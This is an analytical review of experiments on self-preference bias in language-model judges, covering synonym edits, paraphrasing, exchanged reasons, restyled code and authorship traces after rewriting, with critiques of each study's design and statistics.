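The idea that two words might be enough comes from DetectGPT, a method published in 2023 for detecting machine-written text. Changing a few words of a model's own text usually makes the text less likely to that model. Changing a few words of a human's text can make it either more or less likely. DetectGPT produces many slightly altered copies of a text and calculates

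d = log p(original text) − average of log p(altered copies)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. A large d suggests that the model wrote it.

Mahbub and Feng reason that if small changes to a model's own text affect its probabilities this much, they may also affect its ability to recognise that text. The analogy is loose because DetectGPT compares the original with its altered copies, whereas a judge is given only the edited answer. Mahbub and Feng did not measure perplexity, so their results do not show whether judges rely on anything like d.

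The familiarity account also predicts that a judge will favour its own answer less after an edit makes it less predictable. The answers here are short enough for a two-word edit to matter. The reason given for option A has 27 words, or perhaps 35 tokens. If two of those words are replaced with synonyms, each a tenth as likely as the original word, and nothing else changes, perplexity rises by about 14%.

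### Replacing two words

Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, read the question and the judge's answer, picked two words from the reason and suggested a synonym for each. Mahbub and Feng wanted it to avoid very common words such as "the" and any word that appears in the question, so that the answer would remain relevant. In the answer about the Starbusters, it could not have replaced "ship" or "cosmos", but it could have changed "evidenced" to "shown" and "efforts" to "attempts". The chosen option and the rival answer stayed the same. Each judge then repeated the comparison and the recognition test with the edited answer.

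The choice of rewriter may have weakened the test. Three of the five judges are Llama models, and a synonym that Llama-3.3-70B suggests may also be typical of their own writing. A rewriter from another family might have disguised their answers better.

In the harmful cases, self-recognition fell after the edit, especially among the stronger judges, and the judges' accuracy rose. Mahbub and Feng then tested four more judges against the original five models. The table shows how often these judges chose the rival's correct answer in the harmful cases, and how often they identified their own answer overall.

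| Judge | Accuracy in harmful cases: before / after | Self-recognition: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% / 33.5% | 8.3% / 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% / 32.2% | 67.0% / 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% / 31.4% | 76.2% / 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% / 63.9% | 46.2% / 42.8% |

All eight figures moved slightly in the predicted direction. Mistral-Small still chose its own wrong answer in 66.5% of harmful cases, down from 73.2%. Each of the four judges kept more than 90% of its harmful self-preference after the edit. Two words are a small part of an answer's style, so a heavier edit might reduce self-preference more. However, harmful self-preference increased when the judge reworded the whole rival answer.

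Discarding inconsistent verdicts could also have produced some of the gain. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answer in 70 pairs and for the rival in 30. After the edit, 10 of the 70 votes start to depend on the order of the answers, so the researchers discard them. Accuracy rises from 30% to 33%, although the judge never switched to the rival. Most of the gains in the table are about this size. The edit would still have weakened the judge's preference for its own answer, but only enough for the order of the answers to decide those 10 votes. Mahbub and Feng report the share of inconsistent verdicts only for the original answers, so we can't rule this out.

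### Did the synonyms make the answers worse?

Mahbub and Feng ran three checks on the quality of the edited answers. In one, the judges assessed the same edited answers in pairs where other models had written both answers. Every judge's preferences changed significantly more when the edited answer was its own.

This comparison would be unfair if judges had initially voted for their own wrong answers much more often than for other models' wrong answers, because they would have had more votes to withdraw. In the retest by Roytburg and colleagues, the two initial rates were fairly close for all three judges. The rates may have been further apart for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick.

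Mahbub and Feng also used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a stand-in for human judgment and found that the edits had little effect on quality. They then hired 30 annotators through the freelance marketplace Upwork. They drew 500 answers from five models and showed the original and edited versions of each to five annotators, unlabelled and in random order. The 2,500 judgments showed no significant difference in quality. A study of this size could miss a preference for the original of two to four percentage points, but a difference that small in a direct comparison is unlikely to explain the changes in the judges' votes.

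Models may notice edits that people miss. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model edit part of a story written by another, then asked the model that wrote the story to find the edited part. The six models they tested did better than random guessing, though the results varied a lot between pairs of models. A judge might likewise notice that a changed word in its own answer does not fit and count it as a flaw. It would then mark the answer down more than a third-party judge would, for a flaw that human annotators would not see.

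The checks make it unlikely that a general loss of quality caused the judges to favour their own answers less. Mahbub and Feng attribute the change mainly to the judges recognising those answers less. But the third-party check shows only that judges are more sensitive to changes in their own text, which the familiarity account also predicts.

### Judges that favour answers they do not claim

Mahbub and Feng write that weaker models struggle to recognise their own text and show weaker self-preference as a result. Mistral-Small is an exception. It identified its own answer only 8.3% of the time, the lowest rate of the four added judges, yet it chose its own wrong answer in 73.2% of harmful cases, the highest rate. If its recognition rate was the same in those cases, it favoured an answer it did not identify as its own in at least 65% of them.

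The edit also lowered Mistral-Small's harmful self-preference by 6.7 points, but its recognition by only 1.2. Even if Mistral-Small had stopped voting for its own answer every time it stopped recognising it, most of the drop in self-preference would need another cause. For GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.5-Air, the two changes were about equal, as we would expect if recognition were the cause, but the totals don't show whether they occurred on the same answers.

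Mistral-Small's score of 8.3% is far below the 50% that random guessing would give. It may have consistently picked the rival answer as its own, which would mean it could tell the two apart but misidentified which was its own. Or it may have picked whichever answer came first. If the researchers counted it as correct only when it identified its answer in both orders, a judge that always answers "1" would score zero. Mahbub and Feng do not say how they scored recognition answers that changed with the order. If Mistral-Small was just picking the first answer, we can't tell from its score whether it can detect its own style.

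Either way, Mistral-Small does not fit the simple form of the recognition hypothesis, in which a judge favours the answer it would say it wrote. A weaker form could still hold, in which the judge reacts to its own text without being able to report that it wrote it. Similarly, the chat models studied by G. and Lindsey were less uncertain when reading their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* describes self-preference among unlabelled medical answers as an affinity for a model's own output rather than recognition.

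However, if a judge's answers about authorship do not reveal what it has detected, as in the weaker form, then the 0.63 correlation is poor evidence that recognition causes self-preference, because the correlation relies on those answers.

By contrast, the judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* were lenient towards their own code only when they recognised it. One judge with an unclear recognition score does not overturn that result, but it shows that a judge can strongly favour its own answers without identifying them as its own.

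### The effect on correct answers

An edit that makes a judge favour its own answers less may also make it reject correct ones. Mahbub and Feng therefore applied the same edits to pairs in which the judge's own answer was correct, and calculated the change in accuracy over both kinds of pair.

Accuracy rose for six of the nine judges. Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.4 percentage points, and Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-20B gained 2.3 each. The gains for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout and GLM-4.5-Air were half a point or less. Mistral-Small lost 0.3 points, Llama-4-Maverick 1.1 and DeepSeek-V3 2.8. Mahbub and Feng take these results as a sign that synonym replacement preserves legitimate self-preference.

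This is hard to accept in DeepSeek-V3's case. Its own answer was correct in about 66% of its comparisons, and the edit improved its accuracy in the rest. Its overall accuracy still fell by 2.8 points, so it must have become at least four points less likely to choose its own answer when that answer was correct.

The judge whose accuracy rose most had shown no harmful self-preference, and two of the three judges that had shown it became less accurate. This would happen if the edit made judges less likely to choose their own answers, right or wrong. Suppose votes for the judge's own answer fall by 10 points in every kind of pair. A weak model whose answer is wrong in 70% of pairs gains 7 points of accuracy on those pairs and loses 3 on the rest, a net rise of 4. A strong model whose answer is right in 66% of pairs gains 3.4 points and loses 6.6, a net fall of 3.2.

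Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-20B are exceptions, gaining just over 3 points in the harmful cases and 2.3 overall. Unless their answers were wrong in about seven pairs out of ten, they must also have chosen their own correct answers more often after the edit. For these two judges, the synonyms may have improved judgment rather than only shifting votes to the rival.

Mahbub and Feng contrast their synonym-replacement method with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal representation of the text while it judges. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B as it judged news summaries. Their best vectors reversed 97% of its harmful choices, but the four vectors they tested also reversed 47% to 93% of its legitimate ones. Mahbub and Feng misprint this range as 0.47% to 0.93%. Synonym replacement reverses far fewer correct verdicts than steering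 does, but it also corrects far fewer harmful ones.

### Restyled code

Nobody can prove that a rewrite of prose has kept the meaning, but a program can at least check that rewritten code behaves the same way. Mahbub and Feng took solutions to the short Python tasks in MBPP+ from the data of Chen, Wei and colleagues. The judges were Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, and the rivals were six other models. They again selected cases in which the judge's solution was wrong and the rival's was right.

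Qwen3-Coder-480B, which was neither a judge nor a rival, rewrote the judge's code in a different style, for example by turning step-by-step instructions into a single expression. It kept the logic and the comments. The researchers ran both versions on every test case supplied with the task and discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output differed from the original's, so the wrong solutions stayed wrong.

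| Rival | Llama-3.1-70B: accuracy before / after | Llama-3.1-70B: recognition before / after | Llama-3.3-70B: accuracy before / after | Llama-3.3-70B: recognition before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 18% / 18% | 68% / 68% | 14% / 36% | 36% / 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% / 35% | 43% / 32% | 23% / 55% | 14% / 14% |
| GPT-4o | 37% / 37% | 26% / 17% | 39% / 50% | 7% / 4% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 33% / 43% | 47% / 43% | 67% / 83% | 0% / 0% |
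| Mistral 7B | 22% / 22% | 33% / 56% | 38% / 50% | 13% / 13% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 14% / 22% | 39% / 26% | 13% / 13% | 33% / 20% |

Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve comparisons and fell in none, which is some evidence that the effect of style extends beyond reading questions. The link with recognition is weaker, since only five comparisons show both higher accuracy and lower recognition. The largest gain in accuracy, for Llama-3.3-70B against GPT-3.5 Turbo, came with almost no change in recognition. Against Mistral 7B, Llama-3.1-70B recognised its own code more often after the rewrite and was no less accurate.

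Llama-3.3-70B behaved somewhat like Mistral-Small. Against GPT-4o, it identified its own original code 7% of the time but preferred that code 61% of the time, even though the code was wrong.

Many of these figures rest on very few cases. For instance, the accuracies of 67% and 83% against Llama-3.2 1B would be consistent with four and five correct verdicts out of six. The overall direction is therefore stronger evidence than the change in any single row.

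The equivalence check does not cover everything that might affect a judge's choice. Two programs can give the same output even though one is much easier to read. A rewrite may also make a mistake easier to spot, and the judge would then reject its own code more often because it had found the error. Mahbub and Feng report no third-party check of the restyled code, so this explanation remains possible.

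## Putting the rival answer into the judge's words

Replacing two words leaves most of an answer's style in place. Mahbub and Feng therefore had the judge reword an entire answer, this time the rival's, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further than it had with synonyms, but it rose.

### The judge rewords its rival

Mahbub and Feng used the same judges and reading questions as in the main synonym test. They told each judge to paraphrase the rival's answer without changing the meaning, and left the judge's own answer as it was. They then had the judge compare the two answers and, in a separate prompt, identify which one it had written. In one example, Llama-4-Scout rewords an answer by Qwen2.5 about how a village chief called Rhn got his "tooter".

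Suppose the judge answers Feng's question about "The Starbusters" by saying that the crew calculated the route, while the rival correctly says that they sighted alien stars. The rival's only reason is one sentence reporting that the text mentions sighting alien stars. The judge might keep that claim but put it in its own words, as "According to the passage, the crew found their way by sighting alien stars."

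If judges use word choice to tell their own answers from a rival's, rewriting the rival's answer in the judge's words should move self-recognition towards chance. Judges should also choose the rival's correct answer more often. Both effects should appear whether judges favour answers they recognise as their own or answers with familiar wording.

After the rewording, however, the judges identified their own answers more often and chose the rival's correct answer less often. In the main example, DeepSeek-V3, synonym replacement had lowered harmful self-preference, but judge paraphrasing raised it. Mahbub and Feng present these results only in charts and report a significance test for the synonym replacement but not for the rise, so the direction of the result is better established than its size.

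They also tested judge paraphrasing only in the harmful cases, where the judge's own answer is wrong. A judge that favoured its own answers more, right or wrong, would lose accuracy in these cases and gain it where its own answer is right. DeepSeek-V3's answer was correct in about two thirds of its comparisons, so the rewording might have made it a more accurate judge overall.

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. Roytburg and colleagues retested three of the five judges on the same reading questions, but they used the unparaphrased answers.

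### The argument for shared belief

Mahbub and Feng explain the result by shared belief. They reason that once both answers are in the judge's style, the judge can no longer use style to identify its own. The judges still identified and preferred their own answers, so they must have relied on meaning, which a paraphrase preserves. In the harmful cases, the judge's answer states what the judge takes to be true, and the rival's answer contradicts it. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when stylistic cues are gone, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with.

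They arrived at this explanation after seeing the result. It assumes that the paraphrase removed the differences in style, but they did not measure whether it did.

A more serious difficulty is that shared belief explains why self-preference might survive the rewording, but not why it would grow. Suppose that style and belief each add to a judge's preference for its own answer. If s is the advantage from style and b the advantage from belief, the probability that the judge picks its own answer is

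P = σ(s + b)

where σ is the logistic function used earlier for the DBG score. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the judge picks its own answer 73% of the time. If the rewording removes the stylistic advantage and changes nothing else, s becomes 0 and the probability falls to 62%. To keep it at 73%, the advantage from belief would have to double.

This could happen if judges pay more attention to content when two answers sound alike, which may be what Mahbub and Feng mean by shared belief "taking over". They give no independent evidence of this shift. They report that self-preference rises above its level with the original answers, although the word "recovers" in their abstract could describe only a return to that level.

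The increase would also make sense if s were negative to begin with, meaning that the judge favoured the rival's style over its own. Rewording the rival's answer would then remove that advantage. This is plausible for the two small judges, since Roytburg and colleagues found that both gave their own wrong answers fewer votes than other models' wrong answers. It is less plausible for Llama-4-Scout, which favoured its own.

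### Exchanging the reasons

Mahbub and Feng designed a further experiment to test whether a judge favours its own style or its own choice of option. Each answer consists of an option and a reason for choosing it. The rival wrote a reason for the judge's wrong option, and the judge wrote a reason for the rival's correct option. Exchanging the existing reasons would have produced nonsense, such as a claim that the crew calculated the route because they sighted alien stars. The judge then chose between the option it had originally picked, argued in the rival's words, and the option it had rejected, argued in its own words.

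| Comparison | Who argues for the judge's wrong option | Who argues for the correct option | Judge's accuracy compared with the original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | The judge | The rival | – |
| Judge paraphrasing | The judge | The rival, reworded by the judge | Lower |
| Exchanged reasons | The rival | The judge | Lower for the two weaker judges, higher for the three stronger ones |

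The weaker judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, became more likely to choose their original wrong option. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to shared belief, reinforced by the rival's reasoning. The stronger judges, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to choose the correct option once they had written the argument for it. Mahbub and Feng take this as a sign that stronger models recognise their own writing better, and favour it even when it contradicts their earlier choice.

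For the stronger judges, this is hard to reconcile with the first experiment. The correct option was in the judge's own words in both experiments, but accuracy fell when the judge had reworded the rival's argument and rose when it had written a new one. A preference for its own style can't explain both results. The most obvious other differences are the argument itself and the opposing text, which in the exchange was no longer the judge's own.

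Weak and strong judges could differ simply because every judge moves towards the better argument, regardless of who wrote it. For a weak judge, three of the four rivals are stronger models. After the exchange, a better writer usually argues for the wrong option and the weak judge argues for the correct one, so accuracy should fall. For a strong judge, two of the four rivals are much weaker models. Against those two, the better writer now argues for the correct option, so accuracy should rise.

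The researchers later acknowledged this confound and repeated the comparison using only reasons written by the three stronger models, which they assumed were of similar quality. The judges still switched towards the correct option, but less than before. Differences in quality between the writers therefore probably explain some, but not necessarily all, of the original effect.

Restricting the writers to strong models helps because a preference for quality cannot lead every judge to favour its own reasons. If DeepSeek-V3 writes better reasons than Llama-4-Scout, both should prefer DeepSeek-V3's. A switch of similar size by all three judges would suggest that they respond to something particular to their own text.

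But the two exchanged reasons are not equally hard to write. Each model has to defend the option it rejected. The rival answered correctly, so it has to argue for a wrong option that the passage does not support, while the judge can use good evidence from the passage to argue for the correct one. The exchange may therefore produce a weak argument for the wrong option and a strong one for the correct option, even when the models are equally capable. This would raise any competent judge's accuracy, whoever wrote the reasons.

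One way to test this is to show the exchanged pairs to strong judges that wrote neither reason. If they also move towards the correct option, the quality of the arguments has changed. Another way is to have a different strong model write the reason for the correct option. If that reason persuades the judge as easily as the judge's own reason does, authorship does not matter. Mahbub and Feng report neither test for the exchanged reasons.

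### Other explanations for the rise

The explanations below are inferences from the design of the paraphrase experiment, and Mahbub and Feng did not test them. Most of the necessary tests would require little effort, because all five judges have openly available weights and the researchers published the answers and verdicts.

#### The judge may have weakened the rival's argument

A model may do a poor job of restating an argument for a conclusion it rejects. It might change "the text mentions" to "the text suggests", or leave out the detail that made the argument convincing. The reasons in this experiment are only a sentence or two long, so even a small loss could weaken them. The judge would then choose the rival's answer less often because that answer had become worse.

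Results from Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the rival's reasoning matters a great deal, even when the rival chose the correct option. The table shows the average probability that Llama-4-Scout gave to its own wrong answer against each of four rivals that had chosen the correct option. The last column shows how far this exceeds the probability it gave to other models' wrong answers in the same position.

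| Rival with the correct answer | Vote for Llama-4-Scout's own wrong answer | Surplus over other models' wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 25.4% | +6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.0% | +6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | +5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7% | +8.0 |

Llama-4-Scout was about twice as likely to stay with its wrong answer when the correct answer came from a small model. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since those that a small model gets right and Llama-4-Scout gets wrong are probably unusual. But Llama-4-Scout's extra support for its own wrong answers hardly changes from one rival to another. A less convincing rival seems to help any wrong answer, and only a small part of the vote seems to depend on which model wrote the answer.

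Harmful self-preference would also rise if rewording made the rival's answer less convincing. A researcher can test this by keeping the reworded rival answer and replacing the judge's own answer with another model's wrong answer. If votes for the substitute answer also rise, the rewording has made the rival's answer less convincing. If only votes for the judge's own answer rise, the effect depends on authorship or on some feature of the judge's own text.

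A simpler check is to ask human raters and other models whether the reworded answer is as good as the original. Mahbub and Feng did this for synonym replacement. They also tested three more ways of disguising text, comparing how strongly judges react to edits of their own answers and of other models' answers: replacing four words, adding spelling mistakes, and running Tarot, a program designed to hide authorship. They report no comparable check for judge paraphrasing, which changes more of the text than replacing a few words. They also don't print the instructions they gave the judge for paraphrasing, although they print those for the synonyms and the restyled code, so it is unclear whether the judge saw the passage while rewording or had to keep the length the same.

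#### The judge always disagreed with the rival

Mahbub and Feng looked only at questions that the judge got wrong and the rival got right. The two models had therefore chosen different options, and the only answer the judge agreed with was its own. On these questions, a judge that prefers answers it agrees with would vote the same way as one that prefers answers it wrote. The disagreement was also the same before and after the rewording, so it cannot by itself explain the change.

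Pairs in which both models chose the same option would separate the two preferences. The judge would agree with both answers, so any remaining preference would have to come from the reasoning, the wording or the author. If the rise after judge paraphrasing disappeared in these pairs, disagreement would be part of the cause. Mahbub and Feng excluded such pairs because the answer key cannot show which answer is better, but measuring how a judge's preference changes does not require the key.

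Roytburg and colleagues ran a check in which all the wrong answers reached the same conclusion. For a few judges, the results suggest that agreement is not the whole cause of self-preference, but nobody has run that check with a reworded rival answer.

#### Recognition may have measured agreement

A judge can answer "which of these did you write?" by working out which answer it agrees with, so the rise in self-recognition may not be separate support for the idea that judges can identify their own opinions. In the harmful cases, this method always identifies the judge's own answer if the judge reaches the same conclusion as before. The method is also reasonable when the wording doesn't help, since a model that would choose option A today probably chose it earlier.

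Recognition and preference would then both rise after the rewording, though neither caused the other. Shared belief could explain their correlation in the original answers in the same way.

The exchanged reasons could directly test whether the recognition question measures agreement or recognition of the judge's own writing. The judge would read its own option with the rival's reason next to the rival's option with its own reason, and say which reason it had written. If it picks the reason attached to its own option, the question measures agreement. If it picks the reason it wrote, it can detect its own writing even when it disagrees with the conclusion. Mahbub and Feng report only the judges' preferences for these pairs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that judges were more lenient towards code they claimed as their own, but those claims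 could also reflect agreement.

#### The reworded answer may still have been less predictable

Mahbub and Feng assume that text a judge has paraphrased looks to it like text it has written freely, but the familiarity account gives a reason to doubt this. A model chooses both the claim and the words when it writes its own answer, but only the words when it paraphrases. Any wording of a claim it considers false will remain unexpected to it.

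Suppose two reasons of 35 tokens are written in the same style. In each, 34 tokens have an average log-probability of −1, and the remaining token commits the reason to one option. The judge gives that token a probability of 0.6 in its own answer and 0.02 in the reworded rival answer. The perplexities are then about 2.7 and 3.0, so one word that conflicts with the judge's view raises the perplexity by about 10% even though the style is the same.

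Belief and familiarity are therefore harder to separate than the experiment's design allows for, because the judge also assigns a low probability to claims it rejects. This overlap alone explains only why some self-preference would remain. It explains a rise in self-preference only if the paraphrase was less predictable to the judge than the rival's original answer, which could happen if the judge used unusual synonyms when paraphrasing. Comparing the judge's perplexity on its own answer, the rival's original answer and the paraphrase would show whether this happened, but Mahbub and Feng did not measure perplexity.

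#### The discarded verdicts may have changed

Harmful self-preference can rise even when the judge consistently chooses its own answer in fewer cases, because Mahbub and Feng discard every verdict that changes with the order of the answers. Suppose that in 100 harmful cases a judge consistently chooses its own answer 50 times and the rival's 30 times, and is inconsistent in the other 20. Its harmful self-preference is 50 out of 80, or 63%. Suppose the rewording then makes the answers sound more alike, so order decides more of the close cases. The judge now consistently chooses its own answer 48 times and the rival's 20 times, and is inconsistent 32 times. Its harmful self-preference rises to 48 out of 68, or 71%.

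This depends on the judge voting less firmly for the rival than for itself, which is plausible when the two disagree. The share of inconsistent verdicts after the rewording would show whether this is the case.

### Can self-preference be removed completely?

Mahbub and Feng argue from the paraphrase experiment that eliminating self-preference completely is impossible, because a judge's decisions would have to be independent of its beliefs about what is correct. They suggest that research should instead aim to stop judges from relying too heavily on their prior beliefs. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that rewriting both answers in another style, such as a humorous one, also left some self-preference, and they too suspect that content contributes to it.

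Whether the conclusion holds depends on what counts as self-preference. Mahbub and Feng count any vote by a judge for its own answer. Their prompt asks the judge which answer is correct. A model that misread the passage when it answered the question will often misread it again, and will then choose its own answer because it is following the instructions. Rewording cannot prevent this, so their conclusion holds under their definition.

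But a judge that makes this kind of mistake should be just as likely to vote for another model's answer that repeats it. If only the surplus that Roytburg and colleagues measure counts as self-preference, then shared belief is a limit on the judge's ability, and the paraphrase experiment does not show that self-preference cannot be removed. Two of the three judges they tested on these reading questions had no such surplus.

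Mahbub and Feng recommend that a model should not judge its own answers, and that several decisive judges should vote. Replacing the judge removes any preference that depends on authorship, but it removes the effect of shared belief only if the new judge does not make the same mistakes. A majority vote does not help either if most of the judges have misread the passage in the same way.

A judge can give up a wrong answer by changing its beliefs rather than ignoring them. GLM-4.5-Air chose the rival's correct answer in most harmful cases even before any rewording, so its earlier answer did not determine its later verdict. A judge that can reason in writing first, as in the mathematics experiment by Chen, Wei and colleagues, has another chance to work out the solution.

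An outside check can also reduce the role of belief. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on revising text to meet objectively verifiable instructions and found little or no self-preference. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because revising a text is a different task from choosing between two answers. Explicit criteria seem to help less. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, removing the scoring rubric did not weaken self-preference among the medical judges. The paper concludes, partly because the bias persisted under objective rubrics elsewhere, that rubric design is not an effective way to control it.

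The medical results also show that a judge can overrate its own answer without ranking it first. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Shared belief could explain this only if partial agreement with an answer raised its rank.

One experiment is evidence against a general tendency for judges to favour whatever agrees with them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, judges assessed unlabelled selections instead of written answers, so there was no personal style to detect. Each model had a distinctive pattern of choices, so a judge that favours its own opinions should have favoured its own selections. The judges did not do so to a significant degree once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. However, selecting an option differs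 from asserting a fact about a story, and a judge may hold on to a mistaken reading more firmly than to a choice among acceptable alternatives.

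## Rewriting both answers into one style

When a judge rewords its rival's answer, it leaves its own unchanged. A third model can instead rewrite both answers into a new style, so that neither sounds like the judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried this on 500 open-ended AlpacaEval requests and found that the judges favoured their own answers less. Mahbub and Feng found the opposite when the judge paraphrased the rival's answer.

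### The experiment

DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in an "attractive" style and in a "humorous" one. Each judge then compared its own rewritten answer with the other model's. The gold judgment came from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash, without DeepSeek-V3.

The table shows DBG scores for two pairs of models. A DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. The researchers quote scores for one style per pair and show the other results in a chart. Only the Qwen models had instruction training.

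| Judge | Rival | New style | DBG score before / after (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 3.3 / 1.4 | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 18.7 / 7.2 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Humorous | 2.0 / 1.2 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Humorous | 8.4 / 5.9 | 30% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues give no margins of error. With 500 requests, each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the drops of 1.9 and 0.8 points for the two large judges could easily be due to chance.

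Adding the two scores in a pair gives a more reliable figure, because the panel's win rate cancels out. If the 70B model's answers have a win rate of w according to the 70B judge, v according to the 8B judge and g according to the panel, the two DBG scores are w − g and (1 − v) − (1 − g). They add up to w − v, the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same answers. The rewriting narrowed this gap from 22.0 to 8.6 points for the Llama pair and from 10.4 to 7.1 for the Qwen pair. If the two judges disagree on a third of the requests, the standard error of each change is about 3.5 points. The Llama judges therefore almost certainly moved closer together, but the change for the Qwen judges could be noise.

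### Did the rewrite change the quality?

To check that rewriting preserved the content, the researchers compared the original and rewritten answers of one model, the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-70B. They converted both versions of each answer into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and plotted them with t-SNE, which places similar texts close together on a flat map. The originals and rewrites largely overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the rewriting had little effect on meaning.

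This is weak evidence. The answers came from a model that is not in the table, and the overlap may show only that the rewrites stayed on the same subjects. A rewritten recipe will be close to other recipes even if it leaves out a step. Overlap between two clouds of points also doesn't show that each rewrite is close to its own original. A more informative test would compare the similarity between each answer and its rewrite with the similarity between the two models' answers to the same request.

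Even a rewrite that keeps the meaning can make two answers more equal in quality. DeepSeek-V3 writes much better than an 8B model without instruction training, so it may have repaired clumsy sentences in the weaker answers. This could lower the DBG score of a judge that has no preference for itself. If Llama-3.1-8B picks at random, it gives itself a win rate of 50%, and a score of 18.7 means the panel gave its answers a win rate of 31.3%. If rewriting raises the panel's figure to 42.8%, the score falls to 7.2, as in the table, even though the judge still picks at random.

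The effect is different for a judge that really favours itself, because the same bias changes more verdicts when the answers are close in quality. With a bias of b = 0.5, the score would rise from 11.6 to 12.4 points as the deserved win rate rose from 31% to 43%. A smaller difference in quality can therefore explain the fall only if most of the original score came from poor judgment. That is plausible for Llama-3.1-8B, since Roytburg and colleagues found that another small judge, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was practically guessing.

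A judge of similar ability that wrote neither answer could settle the question. If its score for the 8B model's answers falls by as much, the fall is not evidence of self-preference.

### Traces of the author after a rewrite

Some of the self-preference score remained after the rewriting. Content may be one reason, since a judge might prefer the points it would have made itself. But the rewritten answers may also still show who wrote them.

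Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how well a classifier could tell which model wrote an answer. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained the classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. They then had another model, such as GPT-4o mini, paraphrase the answers, translate them into Chinese or summarise them in one paragraph, and trained a classifier on each kind of rewritten text. They did the same with four small open models, with and without instruction training.

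| Text given to the classifier | Five leading chatbots | Four small chat models | The same four without instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that an answer's meaning identifies the model that wrote it more than the exact wording does. The paraphrases don't quite show this, because a paraphrase or translation can keep the layout, length and order of the points. When the researchers replaced all the ordinary text with a placeholder and left only formatting such as headings, lists and bold type, a classifier still named the right chatbot 73.1% of the time. The summaries are better evidence, since a single paragraph removes the layout and most of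 the differences in length. The remaining clues are probably the choice of points and the amount of detail. The researchers describe GPT-4o's answers as tending towards detailed explanation and Claude's as more concise.

Removing the punctuation and shuffling the words of each answer still left accuracy at 88.9% in identifying the model that wrote it. Either the vocabulary or the content is therefore often enough to identify a model, so a rewrite has to change both to hide the author.

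### Why an earlier study found the opposite

*A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) suggested that a single paraphrase hides the author of a text fairly well. The study used texts by human writers and six language models of the time. Its best authorship classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.77 on the original texts and 0.33 after ChatGPT had paraphrased them once. Second and third paraphrases lowered the score only slightly more, to 0.31 and 0.29.

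After paraphrasing, the classifier mostly labelled ChatGPT as the author. When Tripto and colleagues counted the paraphraser as the correct author, the average score fell by only 6.9%. The paraphraser had added its own style, and the classifier used that style to identify the author.

Tripto and colleagues trained their classifiers only on original texts, while Sun and colleagues trained theirs on rewritten ones. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) tried both kinds of training on texts about financial risk written by seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-oss-120B. A classifier based on word frequencies identified the right model for 98.7% of the originals. When trained only on originals, it was 53.1% accurate on paraphrases and 29.0% accurate on texts rewritten in the style of companies' own risk reports, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

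The table shows how well a second classifier, which uses short strings of letters, did after each kind of training. In the last column, its training included the other three kinds of rewrite but not the one it was tested on.

| Rewrite | Trained on originals only | Trained on all four kinds of rewrite too | Trained on the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and back | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
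| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Style of company reports | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |
| Rewrite meant to hide the source | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The rewritten texts therefore still contained traces of the source model, but in a changed form that a classifier had to learn to recognise. This largely explains why the studies from 2023 and 2025 disagree. The figures above 99% may still overstate how much of the source model's trace survives rewriting. The paraphrases came from a model outside the source model's family, so if different sources had different rewriters, the classifier could have learned to recognise the rewriters instead.

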